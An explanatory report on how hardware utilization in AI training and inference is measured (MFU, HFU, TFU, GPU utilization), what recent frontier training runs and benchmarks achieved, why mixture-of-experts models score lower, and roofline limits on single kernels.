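# Headroom between achieved and peak hardware utilization in frontier AI training and inference

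## What does hardware utilization measure?

In artificial intelligence, hardware utilization is the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic speed that a program turns into useful work. The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Companies that train and run large AI models pay for many thousands of these chips whether or not the chips are computing anything. If a program uses 40 percent of the available speed, a better program could recover some of the other 60 percent. No program can recover all of it, because numbers have to travel from memory or from another chip before a chip can add or multiply them. How much is recoverable depends first on how one computes the percentage, and engineers use several measures that can differ by a factor of two or more for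 the same job.

### Matrix multiplication and peak throughput

A large language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on those models, gives an average of about four characters per token for English. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which it multiplies by a series of large tables called weight matrices. The numbers in these matrices are the model's parameters, which training adjusts. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers and represents each token as 16,384 numbers.

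Multiplying an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix takes MNK multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2MNK floating-point operations (FLOPs). FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second, and a TFLOP/s is a trillion of them per second. Matrix multiplication accounts for almost all of the operations in a language model. In BERT, an early Google language model, it made up 99.8 percent of the training arithmetic.

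Nvidia's H100, the GPU on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B, has 132 processing blocks, each containing tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small matrices. In each clock cycle, one block's tensor cores complete 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose units complete 256 operations on 32-bit numbers. Multiplying 132 blocks by 4,096 operations per cycle and a top tensor-core clock of 1.83 billion cycles per second gives about 989 TFLOP/s, the peak throughput on the H100's specification sheet. This peak is calculated from those three design constants, not measured by running a program.

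A chip's peak rate depends on how many bits each number takes. The H100's 989 TFLOP/s figure is for BF16, a 16-bit format. Its peak in FP8, an 8-bit format, is twice as high, at 1,978 TFLOP/s. Specification sheets often double the figure again for "sparsity", where two of every four values are zero. The reference note *peak flops* explains that the chip does no extra arithmetic in this case, and that the doubled figure counts operations the chip skips. Ordinary training has no such zeros to skip, so the figure without sparsity is the sensible denominator for utilization.

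### How much arithmetic a token needs

In training, the forward pass predicts the next token at every position of a text. The backward pass then computes how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error, and an update step adjusts the parameters accordingly. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only forward passes. It starts with prefill, which processes the whole prompt at once, followed by decode, which produces the answer one token at a time. Training and prefill put thousands of tokens through a weight matrix together, but in decode each conversation contributes only one token at a time, so the chip fetches many parameters for little arithmetic and utilization drops.

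The arithmetic per token can be estimated from a model's parameter count. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) observed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, so a model with N parameters uses 2N FLOPs. The backward pass uses another 4N because it computes gradients with respect to both the inputs and the weights of every matrix. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, and inference takes about 2. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, N is the number of parameters used to process each token (the active parameters), which can be a small fraction of the total.

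The rule leaves out attention, the step in which each token looks up information from the other tokens in its context. That work involves no parameters and grows with the length of the context. Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *CCL-Bench 1.0*, a benchmark of AI computing systems, write the full training cost per token as

6N + 12LHQS

where L is the number of layers, H the size of an attention head, Q the number of heads and S the context length in tokens. For inference the two coefficients are 2 and 4. In Llama 3 405B the product HQ is 16,384, so with a context of 8,192 tokens the second term comes to about 0.20 trillion FLOPs, against 2.43 trillion for the parameters. With 131,072 tokens it comes to about 3.2 trillion and outweighs the parameters altogether. Conventions vary here, too. The attention term of Kaplan and colleagues is half as large, which is roughly what a model needs if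 each token attends only to the tokens before it.

### Model FLOPs utilization

Google researchers introduced model FLOPs utilization (MFU) in 2022, in their paper on the language model PaLM. Nvidia (2026), in *Measure GPU Compute Efficiency at Scale with NVIDIA Tensor Flop Utilization*, restates their definition: the number of tokens per second that a system processes, divided by the number it would process if every chip ran at peak throughput and did only the arithmetic of the forward and backward passes. As a formula:

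MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

At six FLOPs per parameter, training Llama 3 405B takes 2.43 trillion FLOPs per token. Meta reports that in one configuration, on 16,384 H100s, each GPU sustained 400 TFLOP/s, or about 165 tokens per second. At the full 989 TFLOP/s, each GPU would process 407 tokens per second, so utilization was 40 percent. (Meta's table lists 41 percent, probably because the 400 is rounded.) Meta's training budget for the model was 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would take 67 days of uninterrupted running at 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 27 days at peak throughput.

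Calculating MFU requires only the elapsed time, the token count and a description of the model, not access to the hardware. The calculation does not depend on how the run was programmed. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (Hagemann, Weinbach and colleagues, 2023) uses MFU for that reason instead of the FLOP rate measured on the hardware, which varies with the system and the implementation.

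But MFU depends on how it is calculated. If the 405-billion-parameter model runs at 165 tokens per second with an 8,192-token context, adding the attention term to the FLOP count raises its MFU from 40 to 44 percent at the same speed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is unusually explicit about such choices. It counts 6 FLOPs per active parameter, including the output layer but not the input embedding. It also excludes repeated work and the attention core, which was about 2 percent of the total in that model's main training phase. The denominator is 2,250 TFLOP/s, the BF16 peak of the Nvidia B300 in use. Even with these choices fixed, MFU falls from 21 percent in steady running to 18 percent when the average includes the slow steps after each restart.

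### Repeated work and busy chips

Before MFU, most reports gave what the PaLM paper named hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU), which is all the FLOPs a chip executes per second divided by its peak rate. HFU differs from MFU when the chip repeats work, as it often does in training. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which may not fit in memory. A common remedy is to discard most of them and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. This adds one more forward pass, so a step takes about 8 FLOPs per parameter per token instead of the 6 needed without recomputation.

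*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper et al., 2022) compares training step times for a model with 530 billion parameters. A step took 49.05 seconds with full recomputation. It took 37.83 seconds with a method that recomputes only the parts that take little compute to redo but a lot of memory to store, at an MFU of 56.0 percent and an HFU of 57.0 percent. The same arithmetic gives the slower version an MFU of about 43 percent and an HFU of about 58 percent. Choosing between the two by HFU would therefore favor full recomputation, even though its steps take 30 percent longer.

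The most commonly seen percentage, the "GPU utilization" that monitoring tools display for Nvidia chips, is a weaker measure than either. It comes from Nvidia's management library, and the company's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time "during which one or more kernels was executing on the GPU". A kernel is the program that carries out one operation on the chip. The reading can therefore be 100 percent when one small kernel occupies a single processing block out of 132, or when a kernel spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) likewise notes that GPU utilization may stay high while MFU drops when memory speed limits the work. GPU utilization is useful mainly for finding chips that nobody is using.

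### Reading utilization from the chip

Calculating MFU requires a correct FLOP formula for every model, which is inconvenient for a company that runs thousands of different jobs. In the Nvidia paper *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) proposed an estimate that needs no such formula, which they named overall FLOP utilization (OFU). Nvidia now calls it tensor FLOP utilization (TFU).

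The estimate starts from a counter on the chip that records the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are executing instructions. That share would equal utilization if the clock always ran at its maximum, because the peak figure assumes the maximum. It doesn't. The chip slows itself down to stay within its limits on power and heat. While an H100 multiplied two 16,384-by-16,384 matrices over and over, its clock moved between about 1,201 and 1,558 megahertz and averaged 1,352, against the 1,830 behind the 989 TFLOP/s figure. So the second step is to multiply by the ratio of actual to maximum clock:

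TFU = share of cycles with active tensor cores × (actual clock ÷ maximum clock)

With tensor cores active in 60 percent of cycles at that average clock, TFU is 0.60 × 0.74, or 44 percent. The number format cancels out because an FP8 instruction does twice as much work per cycle as a BF16 one, and the FP8 peak is also twice as high.

Nvidia presents TFU as a stand-in for MFU, but TFU is closer to HFU because it counts tensor core activity even when the cores are repeating work. It also counts the multiplication of padding. Kernels cut large matrices into fixed-size tiles and fill out the last tiles with zeros, which added 2 to 3 percent to the arithmetic on average for large, well-aligned matrices and up to about 9 percent in total. In one of the paper's cases, the reported MFU of a video-generation model was 26 percent, while the counters gave 34 percent. The formula had left out recomputation,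 and including it raised the reported figure to 33 percent. Pedersen and colleagues treat this as correcting an error, but under the PaLM definition 26 percent was the correct MFU and 33 percent is an HFU.

The estimate is very accurate for isolated matrix multiplications, where the true FLOP count is known exactly. Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 multiplications of random size in each of seven combinations of chip and number format. The raw estimate was typically one or two percentage points too high. After a correction for padding, at least 95 percent of the results in every combination were within two points of the true value.

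The results are messier for production jobs. The paper compares TFU with reported MFU for 608 training jobs, each using between 8 and 5,888 H100s, over two weeks in 2025. The correlation was 0.53 across all the jobs, and rose to the paper's headline figure of 0.78 after the researchers removed 82 jobs whose MFU relied on faulty FLOP formulas. They found those jobs by looking where the two measures disagreed most, so the 0.78 somewhat overstates the agreement, even if the faults were real. Among the remaining jobs, one in six still showed a gap of more than ten percentage points. A later comparison found much closer agreement, with job averages correlating at 0.98 across 174 jobs from one training run on 6,144 newer GB200 GPUs. TFU looks dependable for tracking a large job over time and for spotting one that is running poorly, but less so for ranking two small jobs a few points apart.

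The faulty formulas are perhaps the comparison's most useful finding. One job, training a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 288 GPUs, reported an MFU of 54.27 percent, which made it look like one of the best-run jobs in the fleet. The counters measured 25.58 percent. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before passing it to the expert sub-networks, but the training software, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, computed the FLOPs as if the experts worked at the full 2,048. This inflated the count about threefold. With the formula corrected, the job's MFU was 18.45 percent. Pedersen and colleagues don't explain why the counter reading was still seven points higher, but repeated work and padding would both contribute to such a gap. New model designs appear faster than people update the formulas, so a high MFU for an unusual architecture deserves some suspicion.

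A low reading does not identify its cause. When TFU was lower than expected on a robotics model training on 256 H100s, the team needed a detailed profile of the run to discover that someone had left a debugging option on. The option forced a slow check on the CPUs with every exchange of data between GPUs. Removing it raised TFU 2.5-fold.

### From utilization to headroom

Headroom is the largest speedup still possible for a stated computation on stated hardware. Dividing one by MFU, which gives a factor of 2.5 at 40 percent, is an unreliable way to estimate it. For the 288-GPU job, the result is 1.8, 3.9 or 5.4, depending on which of the job's three utilization percentages is used.

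The shortcut also assumes that 100 percent utilization is attainable, but no real program reaches it. One physical limit is clock speed. The H100 in the matrix test averaged 74 percent of its maximum clock, so it could not have exceeded 74 percent of peak even with its tensor cores active in every cycle. In general, headroom is the highest reachable utilization divided by the achieved utilization. If the clock were the only limit, a run at 40 percent would have a headroom of about 1.8. Other factors lower the limit further. In BERT, the matrix multiplications supplied 99.8 percent of the FLOPs but took 61 percent of the running time. The rest went to operations that MFU and HFU do not count. A run that divides its time this way cannot exceed 61 percent utilization, even if its matrix kernels run at peak speed. Raising that limit requires shortening the other operations or overlapping them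 with the multiplications.

Utilization also depends on which peak is used as the denominator. In the Llama example, 400 TFLOP/s is 40 percent of the H100's BF16 peak and 20 percent of its FP8 peak, so the apparent headroom is a factor of 2.5 with the first and 4.9 with the second. Only a program that does its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers can use the extra factor of two, and that is a different computation, with rounding errors that the model may or may not tolerate. Ding and colleagues always divide by the BF16 peak, so a well-tuned FP8 program could in principle score above 100 percent.

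The training run on 6,144 GB200s normally mixed BF16, FP8 and the 4-bit format NVFP4, but the engineers switched everything to BF16 for some stretches of debugging. Throughput per GPU stayed about the same, but reported MFU rose because the peak in the denominator was lower. Anyone inferring headroom from MFU would have concluded that the run had less room to improve than before the switch. For mixed formats, Pedersen and colleagues use an effective peak, the harmonic mean of the separate peaks weighted by the FLOPs done in each format. This is the same as dividing the total FLOPs by the sum of the shortest times that each portion could take. A GB200 has a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s and an FP8 peak of 5,000, so a job that does half its FLOPs in each has an effective peak of about 3,333. A sustained 1,000 TFLOP/s is then 30 percent utilization, compared with 40 percent against the BF16 peak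 alone and 20 percent against the FP8 peak.

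## What utilization do large training runs reach, and has it risen?

Published figures for complete training runs range from about 20 to 46 percent of peak throughput, and recent figures are no higher than those from 2022 to 2024. Short performance tests of very large models reach about 55 percent. Chips are now so much faster that even a lower percentage yields several times more useful arithmetic per second. Comparisons over time often mix complete runs with short tests, and percentages of 16-bit peaks with percentages of 8-bit peaks, so the apparent trend depends a good deal on which figures are included.

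### Production runs

In a production run, a company trains a model it intends to use, on real data, for weeks or months. Google's production run for PaLM, whose paper introduced MFU, used 6,144 TPU v4 chips. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on modeling AI infrastructure, gives the run's MFU as 46.2 percent and its HFU as 57.8 percent. The TPU v4 has a BF16 peak of 275 TFLOP/s, so at that MFU each chip did about 127 TFLOP/s of useful work.

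Meta reached 400 TFLOP/s per GPU when training Llama 3 405B, which was 40 percent of the H100's BF16 peak. Utilization ranged from 38 to 43 percent across Meta's configurations and was lowest in a late phase with texts of 131,072 tokens. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes the drop to the extra communication needed when 16 servers share the attention work for one text.

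Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with 288 billion active parameters out of nearly 2 trillion. Behemoth was still training at the time, in FP8 on about 32,000 GPUs. Meta describes the utilization as high but gives no percentage and does not name the chip. If the GPUs were H100s, which seems likely, 390 TFLOP/s is 39 percent of the BF16 peak and 20 percent of the FP8 peak.

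The FP8 peak is the fairer denominator for an FP8 run, so the 20 percent figure for Llama 4 is more appropriate than the 39 percent figure, which makes its utilization look similar to Llama 3's. The 20 percent figure may be slightly low, since FP8 training usually leaves some operations in 16 bits. If a tenth of the FLOPs were in BF16, the effective peak would be about 1,800 TFLOP/s and utilization 22 percent. Each GPU did slightly less useful arithmetic per second than in the Llama 3 run, even though FP8 has twice the peak throughput of BF16.

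The most detailed recent figures are for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model that the company Reflection described in November 2026. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, mostly in BF16, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a steady MFU of 21 percent, or about 473 TFLOP/s per GPU, measured against the B300's peak of 2,250. The cloud company Verda lists a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s for the GB300, which would put Beam's MFU at 19 percent.

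The 21 percent already includes gains from a good deal of tuning. For example, Reflection found that one normalization kernel occupied so many of the GPU's processing blocks that communication had to wait. Replacing it cut the time per step by 10 percent.

After the main phase, Reflection trained Beam on longer texts, and its MFU fell to a median of 13.7 percent at a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent at 512,000. Part of this fall occurs because Reflection's formula leaves out the attention core, necessary arithmetic that may take up much of the chips' time at 512,000 tokens.

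The table collects the four runs. Where a source gives only a percentage, the speed is that percentage of the peak shown.

| Model | Year | Chips | Format | TFLOP/s per chip | Peak used | MFU | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | 127 | 275 | 46% | 46% |
| Llama 3 405B | 2024 | 16,384 H100 | BF16 | 400 | 989 | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 2025 | about 32,000, probably H100 | FP8 | 390 | 1,978 | 20% | 39% |
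| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 473 | 2,250 | 21% | 21% |

Four runs are a small sample, and the companies that publish utilization figures are not a random selection. Most leading laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish none for their main models, and their utilization could be much higher or lower than in these four runs.

### Performance tests

Many of the best-known utilization figures come from performance tests, which run a model only long enough to measure its speed. Engineers can choose the batch size and the number of GPUs to suit the software, and the test doesn't have to produce a usable model.

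*Megatron-LM* (2019), Nvidia's paper on splitting a model across GPUs, reports 30 percent utilization for a single V100 GPU training a model with 1.2 billion parameters. On 512 GPUs, a model with 8.3 billion parameters trained at 74 percent of the speed that perfect scaling from that baseline would give, so utilization was about 22 percent. Histories of the subject often start with the 30 percent figure, but the 22 percent figure is fairer to compare with later results from thousands of chips.

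Two years later, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, ran a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100 GPUs. The cluster sustained 502 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s), or 163 TFLOP/s per GPU, which is 52 percent of peak. That percentage is an HFU because the FLOP count includes the forward pass repeated for recomputation. The repeated pass accounts for a quarter of the total, so the MFU is about 39 percent.

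*MegaScale* (2024), from ByteDance, reports an MFU of 55.2 percent for a 175-billion-parameter model trained on 12,288 A100-generation GPUs. MFU was 59.1 percent on fewer GPUs with the same total batch size. Megatron-LM, the software ByteDance used for comparison, reached about 41 percent on the same 12,288 GPUs, 14 percentage points lower than MegaScale.

Patel and Nishball report similar values for the H100. Llama 3 405B ran at about 54 percent in BF16 and 43 percent in FP8, with little change between 576 and 2,304 GPUs. All of these models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. In tests of dense models in 16-bit arithmetic on large clusters, utilization rose from about 22 percent in 2019 to 39 percent in 2021 and about 55 percent in 2024, then leveled off. This rise doesn't show in a list that starts with the single-GPU figure of 30 percent and ends with production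 runs.

Nvidia publishes speeds for its newer chips but not utilization percentages. The November 2025 tables in Nvidia's *Performance* list 2,522 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 3.1 405B and 1,088 for DeepSeek-V3, both on 256 GB300s in FP8. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion. In July 2026, Nvidia's *Setting a World Record for MoE Pre-Training on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* reported 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU for DeepSeek-V3, again on 256 GB300s.

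*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, in which an internal Nvidia model with 2 trillion parameters, 130 billion of them active, ran on 12,288 GB300s at 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is 21 percent of the FP8 peak, or 42 percent of the BF16 peak. The paper's default number format is MXFP8, a kind of FP8 in which small blocks of numbers share a scale factor, but attention stays in BF16. The software hides much of the communication by fetching weights from other GPUs before the multiplications that need them.

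The 21 percent figure is about right for this run. In a related test with texts of the same length, about 8,000 tokens, attention took only 3 percent of the GPUs' total working time. Even if a tenth of all FLOPs ran in BF16, the effective peak would be about 4,545 TFLOP/s and utilization 23 percent. On 6,144 GPUs with the same total batch, speed rose to 1,156 TFLOP/s per GPU because each GPU had twice as much to compute per step.

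| Model tested | Date | Chips | Format | TFLOP/s per chip | Peak used | Utilization | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1.2 billion parameters | 2019 | 1 V100 | 16-bit | 39 | 130 | 30% | 30% |
| Dense, 8.3 billion | 2019 | 512 V100 | 16-bit | 29 | 130 | 22% | 22% |
| Dense, 1 trillion | 2021 | 3,072 A100 | 16-bit | 163 | 312 | 52% (HFU) | 52% (HFU) |
| Dense, 175 billion | 2024 | 12,288 A100 generation | 16-bit | 172 | 312 | 55% | 55% |
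| Llama 3 405B (dense) | 2025 | 2,304 H100 | BF16 | 534 | 989 | 54% | 54% |
| Llama 3 405B (dense) | 2025 | 2,304 H100 | FP8 | 851 | 1,978 | 43% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | Nov 2025 | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 2,522 | 5,000 | 50% | 101% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | Nov 2025 | 256 GB300 | BF16 | 961 | 2,500 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | Nov 2025 | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 1,088 | 5,000 | 22% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (MoE) | mid-2026 | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 1,648 | 5,000 | 33% | 66% |
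| Nvidia internal model (MoE) | Nov 2026 | 12,288 GB300 | FP8 | 1,060 | 5,000 | 21% | 42% |

The 101 percent for Llama 3.1 405B comes from dividing 8-bit work by a 16-bit peak.

### The gap between tests and production

Llama 3 405B appears in both tables. Its test utilization of 54 percent in BF16 is about 1.3 times what Meta achieved in production. The test used newer software and at most a seventh as many GPUs, so the ratio does not measure production losses alone.

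The gap is wider for mixture-of-experts models on the GB300. DeepSeek-V3 ran at 961 TFLOP/s in Nvidia's BF16 test, twice Beam's 473 in steady running. Part of the difference is that Beam has fewer active parameters, so each token requires less arithmetic relative to the fixed overhead of a step. Reflection also kept some of Beam's running sums in 32-bit numbers for stability and used 24 times as many GPUs as Nvidia's test.

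Test conditions also raise the reported figures. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router chooses which experts process each token, and it may send some experts many more tokens than others. The other GPUs then have to wait for those holding the busiest experts. Nvidia's DeepSeek-V3 tests avoid this problem by forcing the router to spread tokens evenly, which real training cannot do without overriding what the router has learned. Fan and colleagues did not force an even spread in their largest runs, so their 1,060 TFLOP/s is more realistic than most figures. The same model reached 1,258 TFLOP/s in a test with forced balance, but that test used 512 GPUs and a simpler method of updating the weights, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to balance.

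### What software alone has gained

When the chip, model and number format stay the same, any rise in MFU is a real increase in speed. Patel and Nishball tracked MFU for training GPT-3, a dense model with 175 billion parameters, on 128 H100s. Between January and December 2024, successive versions of Nvidia's software raised it from 34 to 54 percent in BF16 and from 29.5 to 39.5 percent in FP8, making the job about 1.6 times as fast in BF16 and 1.3 times as fast in FP8. Patel and Nishball credit better matrix multiplication kernels and communication routines that use fewer of the GPU's processing blocks.

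On the GB300, training throughput for DeepSeek-V3 rose similarly, from 1,088 TFLOP/s per GPU in November 2025 to 1,648 in June 2026, a factor of 1.5. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reported 1,233 in March, so most of the gain came after that.

The improvement looks slightly smaller when measured in tokens. In November each GPU processed 4,357 tokens per second. The June tables in Nvidia's *Performance* list 6,304 tokens per second, 45 percent more, alongside 1,640 TFLOP/s for the same test. Dividing FLOP/s by tokens per second gives about 250 billion FLOPs per token in November and 260 billion in June. The November entry leaves out multi-token prediction, the part of DeepSeek-V3 that learns to predict beyond the next token, and the June count matches entries that include it. The two tests therefore differ a little, and the speedup on identical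 work is probably between 1.45 and 1.5 times.

Software accounts for most of the roughly threefold gain in one chip generation that Nvidia's July announcement describes. The announcement compares the record with 606 TFLOP/s on the earlier GB200, which was running old software. In the June tables, the GB200 runs the same model at 1,280 TFLOP/s, so the newer chip is only about 1.3 times as fast when both have current software.

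Nvidia's account of its 2026 benchmark work describes several changes that could explain the extra speed. Engineers merged small kernels and recorded whole sequences of them, so the GPU could replay a sequence without waiting for the CPU to start each kernel. This sped up training of DeepSeek-V3 by more than 8 percent and of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, by 93 percent. They also moved DeepSeek-V3's attention arithmetic from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. If the record run included that change, part of its gain came from lower-precision arithmetic rather than better use of the chip.

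Other training programs improved by much larger factors because they started from a much lower level. According to Digital Citizen's news report *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Sets New AI Training Records*, TorchTitan, a program built on PyTorch, went from 199 to 1,197 TFLOP/s per GPU on DeepSeek-V3, or from 4 to 24 percent of the FP8 peak. A version written in JAX went from 418 tokens per second in January 2026 to 4,082, reaching 1,025 TFLOP/s. Nvidia's Megatron Core was still 1.4 times as fast as TorchTitan and 1.6 times as fast as the JAX version on the same chips, so the choice of training software alone could change a laboratory's training speed by that much.

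Gains of this size seem limited to a chip's first year or two. On the H100, DeepSeek-V3 training sped up by only 9 percent between September 2025 and March 2026, from 1,297 to 1,412 tokens per second per GPU. Patel and Nishball likewise found only slight improvement for the small model Llama 3 8B on H100s between November 2024 and April 2025, nearly two years after the chip's mass deployment began. Gains on the GB300 may be slowing as well. The August 2026 tables in Nvidia's *Performance* list DeepSeek-V3 at 1,635 TFLOP/s, essentially the same as in June, although two months is a short time to judge by.

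### Why mixture-of-experts models score lower

In Nvidia's November 2025 tests on the GB300, the dense Llama 3.1 405B reached 50 percent of the FP8 peak and DeepSeek-V3 reached 22 percent. The spread is wider on the H100, where Llama 3.1 405B ran at 737 TFLOP/s, or 37 percent of the FP8 peak. Qwen3-30B, a small mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, ran at 121 TFLOP/s, or 6 percent.

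*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* traces the difference to the smaller share of running time that such models spend on matrix multiplication, which is under 50 percent in DeepSeek-V3 compared with about 70 percent in Llama 3 405B. The multiplications are also smaller, which tends to leave some of the chip's arithmetic units idle. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so the average expert receives one thirty-second of the tokens.

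The remaining time goes to work that dense models mostly avoid. The software must sort tokens by expert, which adds about 9 percent to a layer's running time even after optimization. It must also send tokens to the GPUs that hold their experts and bring the results back. Before optimization, that exchange can take up to 60 percent of DeepSeek-V3's training time. Splitting the arithmetic among many experts also requires more kernels for the same number of FLOPs, and the CPU takes a fixed amount of time to launch each one.

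Mixture-of-experts models can be a good use of chips despite their low utilization. In the same November tests, each GB300 processed 4,357 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3 and 999 with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3's throughput was more than four times as high at less than half the utilization, because each token needs only about a tenth of the arithmetic. Laboratories accept the lower utilization because they pay for chip time, and a mixture-of-experts model usually needs less of it to reach a given quality. The industry's move from dense models to mixtures of experts would have lowered average MFU even if the software had improved steadily.

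### Why the percentage stayed flat while speed rose

Between the first and last entries in the test record, useful throughput per GPU rose by a factor of 42, from 39 TFLOP/s on a single V100 in 2019 to 1,648 on each GB300 in 2026. Peak throughput rose by a factor of 38, from about 130 to 5,000 TFLOP/s. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of 19, and halving the number of bits per value accounted for the other factor of two. Utilization therefore rose only from 30 to 33 percent, although the workload had become much harder, going from a small dense model on one GPU to a mixture of experts spread over 256.

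Utilization fell from PaLM's production run to Beam's, even though useful speed per chip rose 3.7-fold, from 127 to 473 TFLOP/s, because the chips' 16-bit peak rose 8.2-fold. The two models differ too much to judge the engineers by this comparison.

A faster peak lowers utilization almost automatically, since it shortens only part of each training step. Suppose a switch from BF16 to FP8 doubles the speed of the matrix multiplications and changes nothing else. If those multiplications take up a fraction f of the BF16 step, the whole step becomes

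1 ÷ (1 − f/2)

times as fast. The dense Llama 3 405B sped up by a factor of 1.59 on H100s, which corresponds to an f of about 0.74. DeepSeek-V3 on GB200s went from 857 to 1,048 TFLOP/s, a factor of 1.22, which corresponds to an f of about 0.36. Both values fit the measured shares of 70 percent and under 50 percent reasonably well. The match is only rough, because FP8 adds the work of converting numbers and also reduces the amount of data to move. In both cases the model trained faster while its MFU fell, from 54 to 43 percent for Llama and from 34 to 21 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

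The move to 4-bit numbers has so far widened the gap between peak and achieved throughput even more. In Nvidia's August 2026 tables, Nemotron 3 Super, one of the company's own mixture-of-experts models, ran on 64 GB300s at 831 TFLOP/s in MXFP8 and 864 in the 4-bit format NVFP4, a gain of 4 percent. Verda lists the GB300's 4-bit peak at 15,000 TFLOP/s, three times its FP8 peak. Measured against that peak, utilization would fall from 17 to 6 percent even though the run was slightly faster. An effective peak would be lower, because such runs keep some of their arithmetic in wider formats.

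Delays that used to be negligible also become significant on faster chips. When Nvidia's engineers tuned DeepSeek-V3 for the H100, their main concern was communication between servers. On the GB200, where fast links join 72 GPUs in one rack, the main bottleneck was instead the CPUs, which could not start kernels quickly enough to keep the faster GPUs busy. Much of the engineers' work on the H100 no longer helped.

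Timing adds to the effect, because laboratories buy new chips long before the software for them has matured. The H100 did not reach 54 percent utilization in the GPT-3 test until the end of 2024, about two years after its mass deployment began. Patel and Nishball wrote in August 2025 that nobody had yet completed a large training run on its successor, the GB200 rack. Laboratories buy early because even a poorly used GB300 can outrun a well-used H100. Beam got 473 TFLOP/s from each GB300 at 21 percent utilization, while Meta got 400 from each H100 at 40 percent.

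## How fast can one chip run one operation?

No program could have used all the arithmetic speed that these training runs left idle. Some limits come from the network between chips, but the most basic ones apply even to a single kernel on a single chip. A kernel has to fetch numbers from memory, do arithmetic on them and write back the results. The memory and the arithmetic units each have a top speed, so engineers can calculate a kernel's shortest possible running time before writing it.

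### The roofline model

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published the standard calculation, the roofline model, in 2009. Suppose an operation needs F FLOPs and moves B bytes to or from the chip's main memory. The chip has a peak throughput of P FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of W bytes per second. The arithmetic then takes at least F ÷ P seconds, and the data transfer at least B ÷ W seconds. A chip can do both at once, so the shortest time is the larger of the two:

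shortest time = max(F ÷ P, B ÷ W)

Nvidia's engineers call this the speed-of-light bound. Nvidia's kernel developers measure their work as a percentage of the bound rather than by its speedup over older software, according to *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi et al., 2026), a benchmark of GPU kernels. The bound assumes that data transfer and arithmetic overlap perfectly. A kernel that loaded all its data before starting to compute would take the sum of the two times, up to twice the bound.

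Dividing F by B gives the operation's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs it does per byte moved. The highest speed it can reach is

attainable FLOP/s = min(P, intensity × W)

AMD's *Understanding GPU performance* explains that, on a graph of speed against intensity (arithmetic operations per byte moved), an operation's maximum speed follows a sloped line set by memory bandwidth, W, until it meets a horizontal line set by peak arithmetic speed, P. The lines meet at the ridge point, where intensity equals P ÷ W. Operations below that intensity are memory-bound, and operations above it are compute-bound.

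The H100 has a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so its ridge point is about 295 FLOPs per byte. Nvidia's newer B200 has a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s and a bandwidth of roughly 8 terabytes per second, which puts its ridge point at about 281. The ridge point hardly changed because peak and bandwidth both rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4.

The bandwidth on the specification sheet is slightly higher than the chip can reach. *AutoMegaKernel* (2026), a paper on generating kernels automatically, reports a measured peak of 3,089 gigabytes per second for the H100, 92 percent of the specified 3,350. The measurement used a kernel that only streams data, and no useful kernel can exceed that rate. A memory-bound operation at 92 percent of its speed-of-light bound therefore has no headroom on that chip.

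### Matrix multiplication and normalization

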